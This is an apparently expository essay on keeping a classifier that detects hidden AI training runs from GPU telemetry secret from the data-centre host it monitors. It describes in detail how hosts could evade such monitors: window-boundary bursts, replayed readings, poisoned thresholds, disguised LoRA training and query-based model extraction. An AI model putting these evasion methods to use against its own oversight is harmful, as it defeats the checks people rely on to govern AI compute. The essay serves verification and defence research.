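# Hiding a Verification Classifier from the Party That Runs It

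## What is a verification classifier, and why hide it from the host?

A verification classifier is a program that takes measurements of a computing job and labels the job, for example as "training" or "not training". Such programs are of interest because some proposals would regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through the computers it needs. Developers of the largest models use thousands of specialised chips for months at a time. An inspector can count the chips, but the count doesn't show how they are used. The same chips can train a model or run it to answer users' requests, and a rule may allow one use and forbid the other. From October 2023 until January 2025, a United States executive order required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unsolved technical questions,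 gives such reporting as one reason to automatically classify workloads, the jobs that run on the chips.

The host owns or operates the machines that the classifier runs on, and the verifier wants assurance that the host follows the agreed rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the host the prover, as do many other papers. The host may be a company that answers to a regulator or a state that has signed a treaty with a rival, and in both cases the verifier has to assume the host might cheat. A host that knows how the classifier works can arrange a forbidden workload so that the classifier labels it as permitted, which is called evasion. Keeping the classifier's logic secret from the host is meant to prevent this, but it is difficult because whoever owns a computer can ordinarily read the programs on it.

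### Why the check may have to run on the host's machines

The simplest way to hide a classifier from the host is for the verifier to collect evidence and classify it elsewhere, but the sensitivity of the evidence makes this difficult. The fullest evidence would be the host's code, its training data and its weights, the learned numbers that determine what a trained model does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that in some futures a government would guard this material as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore consider only methods that might protect models, data and code from theft.

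Physical measurements reveal less, but they can still expose details of a model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from side channels, the physical traces that a computation leaves outside the chip. One answer is to analyse the evidence where it arises. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that condense detailed records of a workload into more abstract statements about it, so that only the minimum information leaves the building. This requires a program on the device, such as a classifier, that can derive the statements from the records without human help.

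This reason is stronger when the measurements are more detailed. A host might let the verifier take coarse readings away, and then the classifier can stay in the verifier's office and there is no need to hide it. The problem also depends on who the suspect is. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes a cloud tenant, who rents chips and controls only its own software, from a hardware operator, who controls every layer of software on the machine. Only the operator is a host in the sense used here, because a cloud company can monitor its tenants with a program that they never hold.

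### The running example

Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to run inference (answering users' requests with finished models) but forbids large training runs there. Every chip reports nine signals, known as telemetry, once a second: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, processor core clock speed, memory clock speed, and the traffic sent and received over the chip's link to its server. Rahman and Tajdari used these nine signals, which Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) already supply without measurably slowing the workload. None of the signals contains code, weights or data.

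A classifier on the host's machines cuts each chip's stream of measurements into thirty-second windows of 270 numbers each. It reduces each window to summary features, such as the average power, how regularly the load rises and falls, and how closely power and memory use move together. The features go to a random forest, a collection of decision trees (400 in Rahman and Tajdari's version) that each sort the window by a chain of threshold tests. The forest outputs a probability that the window shows training. If this exceeds a set threshold, the classifier reports "training" to the verifier.

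This can work because training and inference are physically different. Inference runs only forward passes through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a GPU's supply cables and found the update especially recognisable, because memory speed probably limits it and the chip is briefly less active. Across nine GPU models, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly and flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. At that rate, a chip running only inference would produce about 88 false flags among its 2,880 windows a day, so the verifier also needs a rule for how many flags should raise an alarm. The classifier's threshold and this alarm rule are both part of the logic an evader would want to know.

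### Three requirements that can fail separately

Saying that a verification classifier must be "secure" can mean three different things. *Logic secrecy* means the host cannot learn how the classifier reaches its labels. *Integrity* means the host cannot alter the classifier or the measurements that go into it. *Host confidentiality* means the verifier does not learn the host's secrets.

Logic secrecy can fail in the data centre even when nothing else does. Someone working for the host could copy the classifier from the verifier's office without anyone touching the monitoring equipment or anything confidential leaving the data centre. The host then reads the code, finds the thresholds and the window length, and reshapes its training until every window falls on the permitted side. The classifier still runs as designed, but it reports "not training". Rahman and Tajdari tested this case in their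 last round of attacks, which they liken to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier. In one attack on a classifier with five-second windows, the attacker ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows, so that training filled 40% of the ten seconds but less than half of either window.

A secret classifier can still be fooled if nothing protects the integrity of its inputs. The host controls the software that fetches the nine signals, so it can record a day of honest inference and play the recording back while the chips train. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that no improvement to the classifier can detect this, and they prefer a probe that the verifier owns. Rahman and Tajdari keep the built-in signals and acknowledge that their results hold only if hardware protects the readings at the source, authenticates them on the way to the verifier, and prevents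 the host from swapping in a classifier that labels everything as inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists a power trace that nobody can forge among its assumptions.

A sound meter and sound code do not quite guarantee integrity either. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that the verifier fits to recordings of the host's permitted work. The detector scores each window of a recording by how unlike that work it is, and the verifier sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate batch of recorded windows exceed it. If the host secretly trains during the recording, high-scoring training windows enter the batch, and once they make up 5% of it, the threshold falls among their scores. Adding 18 training windows to 340 permitted ones reduced detection of one run, in which training shared the chip with permitted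 inference, to zero, and no alarm on permitted work revealed the failure.

Host confidentiality can fail even if the classifier stays secret and nobody tampers with it. A program could send the verifier its raw readings along with the label. A subtler program could encode information in the labels themselves. One label per chip every thirty seconds comes to 2,880 bits a day, so 10,000 chips could send a dishonest verifier 3.6 megabytes a day. Nine coarse signals may hold little worth smuggling out, but a classifier with access to the chips' memory could leak more valuable data. Sending a single label a day for the whole building would remove almost all of this capacity, but the verifier would learn less.

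Logic secrecy makes host confidentiality harder to establish, because a host that isn't allowed to read the program can't see what else it does. Logic secrecy is also worth little without integrity, because a host that can replay old readings doesn't need to study the classifier. And it adds little if the classifier would catch even a fully informed host. Hiding the classifier is therefore useful when the measurements are trustworthy and the host could beat the classifier only if it knew how the classifier worked.

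### White-box access, black-box access and Kerckhoffs's principle

Attackers can know more or less about the classifier. White-box access is knowledge of its code, features and parameters. The window-boundary trick needs some of this knowledge, because the attacker has to know where the boundaries fall. Black-box access is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing what happens in between, and it can be enough to evade the classifier. In another of Rahman and Tajdari's attacks, the evader ran a copy of the classifier next to its workload. It trained while the copy's estimated probability that the workload was training stayed below 0.30, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. The attacker in that round knew the classifier's internals, but this attack uses only the score, so a sealed copy with unreadable code would have worked just as well if it displayed its output.

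So hiding the code and hiding the answers are separate tasks. Much else is nearly impossible for the verifier to hide. The host knows what the agreement forbids, can see which sensors are on its premises, and can record its own chips at work and train its own classifier on the recordings.

In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. In modern cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Many people have to know a design, so it eventually leaks and someone has to invent a new one, whereas a key is a short random number that its owner can change in a minute.

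In the running example, the design consists of the chosen signals and features and the random forest. If the scheme works only while the host doesn't know the design, one leak is enough to defeat it. Secret parameters that the verifier can redraw are closer to a key. For instance, the verifier might start the windows at a random moment each day. An evader with four-second bursts and five-second windows would no longer know when to run the bursts, and four out of five would fill more than half of some window. But the evader can switch to bursts of two seconds in every five, which keep training at 40% of any five-second window wherever it starts, so the random start stops only an evader whose training steps don't fit into two seconds.

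Unlike a wrong cipher key, which decrypts nothing, a classifier with the wrong parameters will still classify most windows the same way as the verifier's, because both depend on the same physics. A disguise that gets past one will often get past the other. Secret parameters therefore protect the verifier only to the extent that they make the host's best disguise fail.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) go further than Kerckhoffs's principle requires, because their method has no secret key. Their operator knows the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the meter's specification, and lacks only the random noise in the readings. They then ask how much such an operator must give up to hide training, a question a verifier can answer without keeping any secret.

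### What verification studies say about gaming, and about hiding

Reuel and colleagues list two open problems in classifying workloads. The first is whether the high-level data that cloud companies already collect can support reliable classification without exposing customers, even as hardware, software and algorithms change. The second is that customers might evade classification by adding noise to their use of the chips, or by splitting a workload across several accounts, providers or clusters. The survey calls the design of methods that resist or at least detect this "an open challenge". Scher and Thiergart, who have a well-funded state in mind, think many methods would be easy to spoof, for example by training 20% more slowly to resemble inference. They suggest that an inspector read the code once while recording the chip's power use, then compare later readings with that record. Baker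 and colleagues expect that the host could evade monitoring on or beside the chips until research advances considerably.

The experiments of 2026 defined the problem more precisely but did not solve it. Rahman and Tajdari's hardened classifier caught between 43% and 87% of previously unseen white-box disguises, and Kimpson did not test an operator that tunes its disguise against the detector.

None of these works describes a built classifier that hides its logic from the host, and the research literature doesn't seem to contain one. Researchers in the field usually favor openness. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited others to defeat it. Harack and colleagues include "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices, a heading that closely resembles Kerckhoffs's principle. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled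 Guarantees*, propose a processor that monitors the use of an AI chip and checks it against agreed rules. They want the whole system to be open source and auditable so that people can be confident it contains no back door.

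## How much does an evader gain by knowing the classifier?

When Rahman and Tajdari gave evaders the internals of their classifier, the most successful disguise escaped it 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that evaders can beat a classifier they know, but it doesn't show how much the knowledge helped, because the study didn't test the same evaders without it. Rahman and Tajdari also recovered much of the lost protection by retraining the classifier, which is a different remedy from hiding it.

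### The experiment

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to large data-centre processors. They count 162 distinct workloads, although their breakdown by type totals only about 150. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs (421) used some disguise.

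They computed 166 features from each window of telemetry and fitted the 400-tree random forest described earlier. They split the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated. This gave the 98.2% accuracy and the 3.06% false-positive rate. The split keeps all windows of one run together, but other runs of the same workload, including runs with the same disguise, can be in the training data. The 98.2% therefore mostly measures how well the forest classifies kinds of work it was trained on.

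New kinds of disguise are harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari sorted their disguises into 20 families and left out one family at a time, training the forest on the others and testing it on the one left out. Average detection was 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds of the contest, and 92.2% over all 20, including the two from the last round, when the evader had white-box access. In five families, though, the forest caught fewer than 90% of cases. Three of those five came from evaders without white-box access, and in the worst of these three the forest caught 59%.

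In each round of the contest, new disguises targeted weaknesses in the current classifier, which was then retrained on them. The table gives the share of disguised training the classifier caught, from the least to the most detectable strategy.

| Round | Classifier from before the round | Retrained classifier, strategy held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
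| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, white-box | 6–100% | 43–87% |

When the retraining included examples of a strategy, the classifier caught that strategy 100% of the time in every round. A real verifier could not count on this, because it would have labelled examples of a strategy only if it had thought of the strategy or had already caught somebody using it.

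### The white-box round

In round five, the evader had access to the internals of the round-four classifier. Rahman and Tajdari tried eight variants of disguised full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and three of disguised low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. The round-four classifier's detection rate ranged from 6% to 100% across these variants, so knowing the classifier did not guarantee evasion.

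They then retrained the classifier with new features and more recordings of ordinary inference by large models. When they held out the fine-tuning family, the new classifier caught 87% of it, and when they held out the LoRA family, it caught 43%. The figure "43–87%" is just these two averages, and the lower one comes from three variants.

The evader in this test had read the old classifier but faced a new one. The 43–87% range therefore measures how well disguises built for a stolen classifier work after the verifier has replaced it, not how well a classifier does against an evader who knows it.

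### A secret classifier and a fresh one

A classifier is secret if the evader has not read the version in use. It is fresh if the verifier has changed it since the evader designed the disguise. Round five changed both conditions at once by using a retrained classifier that the evader hadn't seen. The table shows which combinations of secrecy and freshness this left unmeasured for the white-box disguises.

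| | Evader has read the version in use | Evader has not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since the disguise was designed | 6–100% caught | not tested |
| Retrained since then | not tested | 43–87% caught |

Measuring the value of secrecy alone would require giving the same evaders the same time and the same target classifier, with and without access to its internals. The earlier rounds are a poor substitute for that experiment, and their results conflict. In round four, single-GPU disguises escaped the existing classifier at most 17% of the time. If the rise to 94% in round five came entirely from reading the classifier, secrecy is worth a great deal. But in round two, disguises escaped the existing classifier up to 80% of the time without access to its internals, and one escaped the original classifier every time. Evaders may not need that access when their type of disguise is new to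 the classifier.

The evaders in the early rounds also had inside knowledge. Rahman and Tajdari acted as both verifier and evader, so they designed each batch of disguises knowing where the current classifier was weak. A real host would have to find those weaknesses some other way, so the earlier rounds may overstate what an outsider could do.

The other missing test is to retrain an openly published classifier repeatedly. The evader would read each new version and design a new disguise, the verifier would retrain again, and the results would show whether the evader succeeds less often over time. Rahman and Tajdari ask for more white-box rounds because they don't know whether resistance builds up or whether an evader with access can always win. They also did not measure how much the white-box disguises slow training, and a 94% escape rate is worth much less to a host if they slow it severely.

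If a verifier's protection comes mainly from keeping the classifier secret, a single theft undoes it. If it comes mainly from retraining the classifier, a stolen copy loses value at the next retraining, and protection depends on how often the verifier can retrain and whether each version differs from the last in ways that matter to the evader. The evidence suggests that retraining helps somewhat, since the replacement classifier caught most of the disguised fine-tuning. It seems to help less with LoRA, where more than half of the disguised training still got through.

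### What a different sensor found

Gargiulo and Kulp ran a similar contest with a probe that sampled the supply current of one Nvidia H200 about ten million times a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry arrived once a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computation, and another 680 traces of training under four evasion strategies. They classified the traces with two random forests, using 30 features. The first forest separated AI from other work, and the second separated training from inference. Together, they were right about 97% of the time on undisguised work by models held out of the forests' training data.

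The classifier was tested separately on new models and new strategies. When it had seen every strategy but not the model under test, it caught all of the disguised training for three strategies and 86–100% for the fourth, a disguised form of LoRA. When it had seen the model but not the strategy, it still caught at least 99% for the first three strategies, but only 48–88% for disguised LoRA. A new strategy therefore reduced detection more than a new model did. Similarly, Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier fitted to eight GPU models correctly labelled at least 99.4% of undisguised work on the ninth.

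In both studies, retraining defeats most disguises, and LoRA is the hardest case. Their similar headline ranges measure different things. Rahman and Tajdari's 43–87% has the averages of two families as its endpoints, while Gargiulo and Kulp's 48–88% is a statistical interval for one strategy across 17 models. Gargiulo and Kulp also compare their results with a 98.2% average that they attribute to Rahman and Tajdari's tests on unseen strategies, but 98.2% is the overall accuracy. The average on unseen strategies is 92.2%.

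The LoRA results are the closest thing to the missing comparison between evaders with and without access to the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp did not tune their disguise to their own classifier, yet it did nearly as well as the white-box version had done against telemetry, even though the sensor was much faster. Reading the classifier may add little for this kind of training, because LoRA leaves such a small trace to begin with. But Gargiulo and Kulp already knew from the telemetry study that LoRA was hard to detect. A host could learn the same from any published classifier, and would then benefit from white-box access to a classifier that was not being used to monitor it.

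Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in current when training updates the weights. With this rule, the classifier caught 98–100% of disguised LoRA. They devised the rule after studying the disguise, so the result again shows how a new defence performs against an old attack. They did not test an evader who knew the rule.

Retraining on disguises can also make a classifier worse at recognising honest work. Kimpson applied two forests that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from the same type of GPU. The forest trained with disguised examples caught all three runs in which hidden training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, as training. The forest trained without them mislabelled 2.4% of prefill windows but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. Kimpson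 used a much smaller model and a slower recorder, which may explain part of the failure. Kimpson found nothing in either forest that would have revealed the problem in advance, so a verifier that retrains often would need to test each version on the host's permitted work.

### Training across several chips

Large training runs, which use many chips at once, matter most for the proposed agreements. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of disguise on machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs. When they retrained the classifier with one family held out, it caught between 99.6% and 100% of that family.

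They attribute this to the fact that chips training one model have to keep exchanging results. Each chip computes part of the update, and the chips combine the parts before the next step. Inference on a large model also involves traffic between chips, but in a different pattern, so a disguise has to hide the training pattern as well as everything that gives away training on a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari say that their classifier learned to recognise such exchanges over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. But none of their nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier presumably detects side effects of that traffic, such as power rising and falling as chips compute and then wait for one another.

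The result provides little evidence about secrecy, because all four families date from round four, before the evader had white-box access. Before retraining, the classifier caught as little as 71% of multi-GPU training. The four families are also similar enough that the classifier may learn most of what it needs to catch one of them from the other three. Nobody in the study designed a multi-GPU disguise with access to the classifier's internals. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to stay recognisable on larger clusters because of its communication needs, but they did not test more than one machine at a time.

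### How far energy can replace secrecy

Rahman and Tajdari give a more general reason to think detection has the advantage. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), because it includes a backward pass. A host can change when it uses this energy or do less training, but it can't remove the difference without giving up the step that changes the weights. The argument applies equally to a host that has read every line of the classifier. If it were enough on its own, there would be little reason to hide the classifier.

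The weak point is the condition "for the same number of tokens". A host that trains on one million tokens uses about as much energy as a host that runs inference on three million. A power meter doesn't count tokens, so the verifier can't tell that the energy is too high unless it knows how much permitted work the chips actually did. It needs a trustworthy record of that work, which a secret classifier doesn't provide.

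The energy used per operation also varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives how much hidden work this variation could cover. Suppose the declared work fills a share *h* of a chip's capacity, and each declared operation may honestly cost anything from *r*(low) to *r*(high). The verifier must accept a total based on *r*(high). If the host really pays *r*(low), it can spend the difference on hidden operations, at a cost of *r*(hidden) each. As a share of the chip's capacity, the hidden work that energy alone allows is at most

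*h* × (*r*(high) − *r*(low)) / *r*(hidden) + *b*,

where *b* allows for uncertainty about the power that the chip draws for things other than computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On an Nvidia A100 GPU, with the number format of the declared work already checked, the two energy values for declared work were 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules per operation, the value for hidden work was 0.51, and *b* is about 0.26. At *h* = 0.42 the formula gives 1.16, so in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden operations may use a number format that runs twice as fast. This is an upper limit, and there may be no single schedule that reaches it, but in runs with matched energy the hidden work came to as much as 41% of capacity.

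The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can also repeat the declared work on its own hardware, observe the chip's clock speed, and make some restrictive assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's background power. For now, the host can falsify any clock reading the verifier gets. None of these conditions requires hiding a classifier, so energy measurements can replace secrecy to the extent that the verifier can meet the conditions.

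Rahman and Tajdari's own results don't show energy having this effect. They added cumulative-energy features in round three, but white-box LoRA still escaped more than half the time in round five. In the two-stage version they describe for deployment, the forest that separates training from inference doesn't receive absolute power levels. They removed these so that the forest wouldn't depend on particular chips and an evader couldn't fool it by imitating another chip's usual levels. The forest relies instead on the shape and rhythm of the signals, which a host can change more freely than its total energy consumption.

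The energy argument is more persuasive as a claim about how much extra power and computing time a disguise takes. On a desktop computer with a metered plug, Rahman and Tajdari found that the equipment outside the GPU drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts under some of the disguises. The meter at the wall recorded this extra consumption, but the GPU's own counters missed it. Gargiulo and Kulp measured training speed on four of their models and found that it fell by 28–69%. At the upper end, a host would need more than three times as long, or more than three times as many chips, to process the same training data.

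An energy penalty of this size is a serious obstacle to a months-long training run on thousands of chips, but it matters much less for a small LoRA job that might take a few hours. It therefore reduces the need for secrecy most for the largest runs and barely reduces it for small jobs, which were also the hardest for both classifiers to detect. Whether an agreement needs a secret classifier depends partly on whether it has to forbid small jobs.

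Kimpson and colleagues tested the large-scale case in simulation, against their fully informed operator. Their detector tracks the regular rhythm of training steps in a whole data centre's power draw. When the operator didn't try to hide, it caught at least 96% of training in five-minute observations, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest strategy they tried hid training in 73% of those observations. Over a full day, though, the small excess of alarms added up, and the detector caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

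That strategy made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though it did not slow the computation down. In a small training experiment, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, and still 81% more after tuning the training settings to suit the disguise. In 25 of 200 simulated runs, knowing the detector let the operator escape the test however long the verifier watched, because the evidence did not build up over time. Those operators would still have needed nearly twice the computation, if the increase measured on a model of 30 million parameters also holds for the largest models.

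## What can the host learn just by running the classifier?

Even if the verifier hid the classifier's code perfectly, a host that could choose the input workloads and see their labels could still learn from the results. No method of hiding the code can prevent this, because the hidden program must give the same labels as the original. At best, hiding the code reduces white-box access to black-box access, which the strongest definitions of obfuscation treat as the ideal.

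The protection a black box gives depends on the function inside it. If a manageable number of answers is enough to rebuild the function, anyone who can query the program freely can do so, however unreadable its code is. Researchers call this model extraction.

Some functions are hard to learn from queries alone. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a filter that checks a list of yes-or-no features and accepts exactly two combinations. An evader who knows one can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search, and 40 features already allow about a trillion combinations. Passwords are hard to guess for the same reason. A verification classifier can't be that selective, because honest inference produces endlessly varied readings and the classifier has to accept nearly all of them. The host therefore knows many permitted inputs from the start, and its own training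 runs supply inputs that the classifier is likely to flag.

### Ten answers, or about 180

A logistic classifier, one of the simplest kinds, shows how the counting works. Suppose it takes nine inputs, such as the average of each of the nine telemetry signals over a window. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *c* to get a score:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉ + *c*.

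It then converts the score into a probability of training, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). The nine weights and the constant make ten unknowns.

If the host sees *p*, it can calculate *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each answer then gives one linear equation, and ten independent equations determine all ten unknowns. For instance, the host could set every input to zero to find *c*, then set one input at a time to 1 to find each weight. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) solved such equations for models with up to 112 inputs. They needed 41 queries on average, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion.

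If the host sees only the label, each answer shows which side of a boundary the input lies on. For a logistic classifier the boundary is flat, and nine points in general position determine a flat boundary in nine dimensions. To find a point on the boundary, the host starts with a flagged input and a permitted one and tests the input halfway between them. It keeps the half whose ends have different labels and repeats. Twenty halvings shrink the gap to about a millionth of its original size, so finding nine points takes about 180 queries. These queries don't show how steeply the probability changes near the boundary, but the host doesn't need to know that, because only the label can raise an alarm.

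A real attack may take more queries. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a label-only search devised by Lowd and Meek, they needed about 50 queries per unknown, which would be 500 in this example. They also tried repeatedly training a copy on the answers received so far and then querying the inputs on which the copy was least certain. This reached 99% agreement after an average of 827 queries. The search took an average of 2,050 but gave a closer match.

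### From spam filters to language models

Learning theorists had long studied how to reconstruct a function from labels alone. Lowd and Meek studied spammers, who can evade a filter without reconstructing it. In their model, the evader has a preferred input, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and each change to it carries a penalty. Among the versions the filter lets through, the evader looks for the one with the lowest total penalty. For a host, the preferred input would be the telemetry of undisguised training, and the penalty would be lost training speed. If the classifier is linear and each penalty is proportional to the size of the change, the best disguise alters only the feature that moves the score furthest per unit of penalty. The host has to find that feature and how far to change it, but it can tolerate errors in the other features' weights.

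With yes-or-no features, evasion can be easy even where copying is hard. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But if all changes count equally, their algorithm always finds a way to evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

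The algorithm was tested on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The search failed at the first step in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because no change it was allowed to make revealed a word that affected the filter's decision. In the remaining runs, the median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the spammer's word list. More than half of the disguises took at most 17% more word changes than the minimum.

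By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller companies such as BigML were running customers' models online, and most of these services returned a probability with each label. Tramèr and colleagues set up models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then used queries to copy them. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

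*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) extended extraction to the last layer of commercial language models, but not to the earlier layers. The last layer multiplies a hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, by a matrix **W** to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the lists of scores all lie in an *h*-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then work out **W** up to a change of coordinates. Services usually return less than the full list, such as the log-probabilities of the top few tokens, so the attack first reconstructs the scores from those.

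Extraction from labels alone has also advanced. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented an attack whose running time was supposed to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) found that a neuron that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker finds an input that switches it off, and that this becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. A deep network's exact parameters may therefore stay secret from someone who sees only its labels.

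### Why a 400-tree forest is harder to copy

Equation-solving doesn't work on the random forest in the running example, because the forest's output changes in jumps. Each tree's threshold tests divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and overlaying all 400 trees divides it into smaller ones. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a method for copying a forest exactly and shows that, with *n* distinct thresholds spread over *p* features, it needs on the order of (*n*/*p*)^*p* queries in the worst case. For 90 thresholds spread evenly over nine features, that is on the order of a billion queries. In the worst case, the label of one box gives no clue to the label of the next, so the attacker has to query them all.

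Real forests can be far simpler. Khouna and colleagues made an exact copy of one with 100 trees and about 6,900 nodes, using about 130 queries. Many of its trees were redundant because it had only five features, each with a limited set of values. Each answer was also unusually informative, because it gave the nearest input that would receive the opposite label. Companies provide such answers, called counterfactual explanations, so that rejected loan applicants can see what to change. A host that disputes a false alarm might reasonably ask for one too, but providing it would reveal a point on the classifier's decision boundary.

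The cost of extraction depends on the content of each answer as well as on the model:

| Target | Content of each answer | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks with 20 hidden units (Tramèr and colleagues) | Probabilities | 5,410 on average for a copy over 99.9% accurate |
| The same networks | Label only | 108,200 on average for a 99% copy |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves (Tramèr and colleagues) | Label and confidence | 1,722 |
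| Decision tree with 318 leaves (Tramèr and colleagues) | Label and confidence | 101,057 |
| Forest of 100 trees on five features (Khouna and colleagues) | Nearest input with the opposite label | About 130 |

None of these rows covers a forest that outputs only labels. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that forests would resist extraction better than single trees, because the attacker sees only the combined vote, but they didn't test any. *BarkBeetle* (2025) lists reliance on rich extra information or many queries among the weaknesses of earlier attacks on decision trees. Any protection that voting might offer assumes the attacker sees only the vote, but *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the structure of individual trees from physical traces of the computation.

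An evader doesn't need an exact copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which copies that agreed with a neural network only about 80% of the time were good enough for designing inputs that fooled the original. Nobody seems to have shown the same for forests that read telemetry, but the host in the running example starts from a better position, because it can fit its own forest to recordings of its own chips. If both forests classify 98.2% of ordinary windows correctly, they can disagree on at most 3.6%, so the host has a copy that agrees with the original on at least 96.4% of ordinary windows before it queries the classifier.

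Such a copy doesn't reveal the mistakes an evader exploits, which are those the verifier's forest makes on disguised work. But the host can design disguises against its own forest and use queries only to check whether they also pass the real one. Each check needs one answer, while full extraction needs many thousands, so a defence that only makes full extraction harder may not be enough.

### Sending the verdict only to the verifier

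The most direct defence is to encrypt each label so that only the verifier can read it. The host can then supply inputs but can't learn from the resulting labels. Running a second copy of the program in its own laboratory doesn't help the host either, as long as that copy also encrypts its labels. The encrypted messages must all be the same length and follow a fixed schedule, or their size and timing could reveal the labels.

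However, the verifier has to act on some of the flags, and the host sees those actions. A request for records or a sudden inspection suggests that the classifier flagged something. The verifier can blur this signal by also inspecting at random, but the host can still learn when a disguise has worked. If the verifier inspects after every flag and on one unflagged day in five, the host cannot be sure what caused an inspection, but a day without one proves that the disguise passed. To hide successes as well, the verifier must leave some flags unanswered. Inspections reveal nothing only if they are unrelated to the flags, which would make the classifier useless.

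At one a month, 180 answers of this kind would take 15 years. About half the tests in a binary search end in a flag, so the host would also have to explain about 90 alarms. It could run permitted jobs that resemble training, so that every inspection found nothing wrong, but so many false alarms would look suspicious. Checking three or four finished disguises would take only three or four months. Lowd and Meek left open how much an evader can learn by passive observation when test queries are impractical. A host that sees only the verifier's reactions is in a similar position.

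### Delaying and rationing the answers

If the verifier may respond at any time within six months, the host can't treat a disguise as safe until the six months are over. This delay also slows a binary search, in which each test depends on the previous result. It is much less effective against tests that the host can run in parallel. For example, the host can send all ten queries that solve the logistic classifier at once. If the host sees only labels, it could use a thousand chips to try a thousand settings at the same time and locate a boundary point to within a thousandth in one round, provided the verifier's reaction showed which chips it had flagged.

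Delay also hurts the verifier, since a training run of a few months might finish before anyone responds. Delay is more useful if the verifier retrains the classifier in the meantime, because the host then receives answers from a version no longer in use. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge needed to defeat today's classifier would be useful tomorrow. The telemetry experiments suggest that such knowledge often remains useful for LoRA and less often for full fine-tuning.

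If the host can see the labels, banning extra queries hardly matters, because ordinary monitoring already produces so many answers. At one label per chip every thirty seconds, 10,000 chips generate 28.8 million labels a day, while the longest search in the spam experiments took about 6.5 million queries. Showing the host only one combined verdict a day for the whole site would limit what it learns much more. So would a counter that shuts the program down after a fixed number of runs, but the host could restore an earlier saved state and start the count again unless the hardware prevented it.

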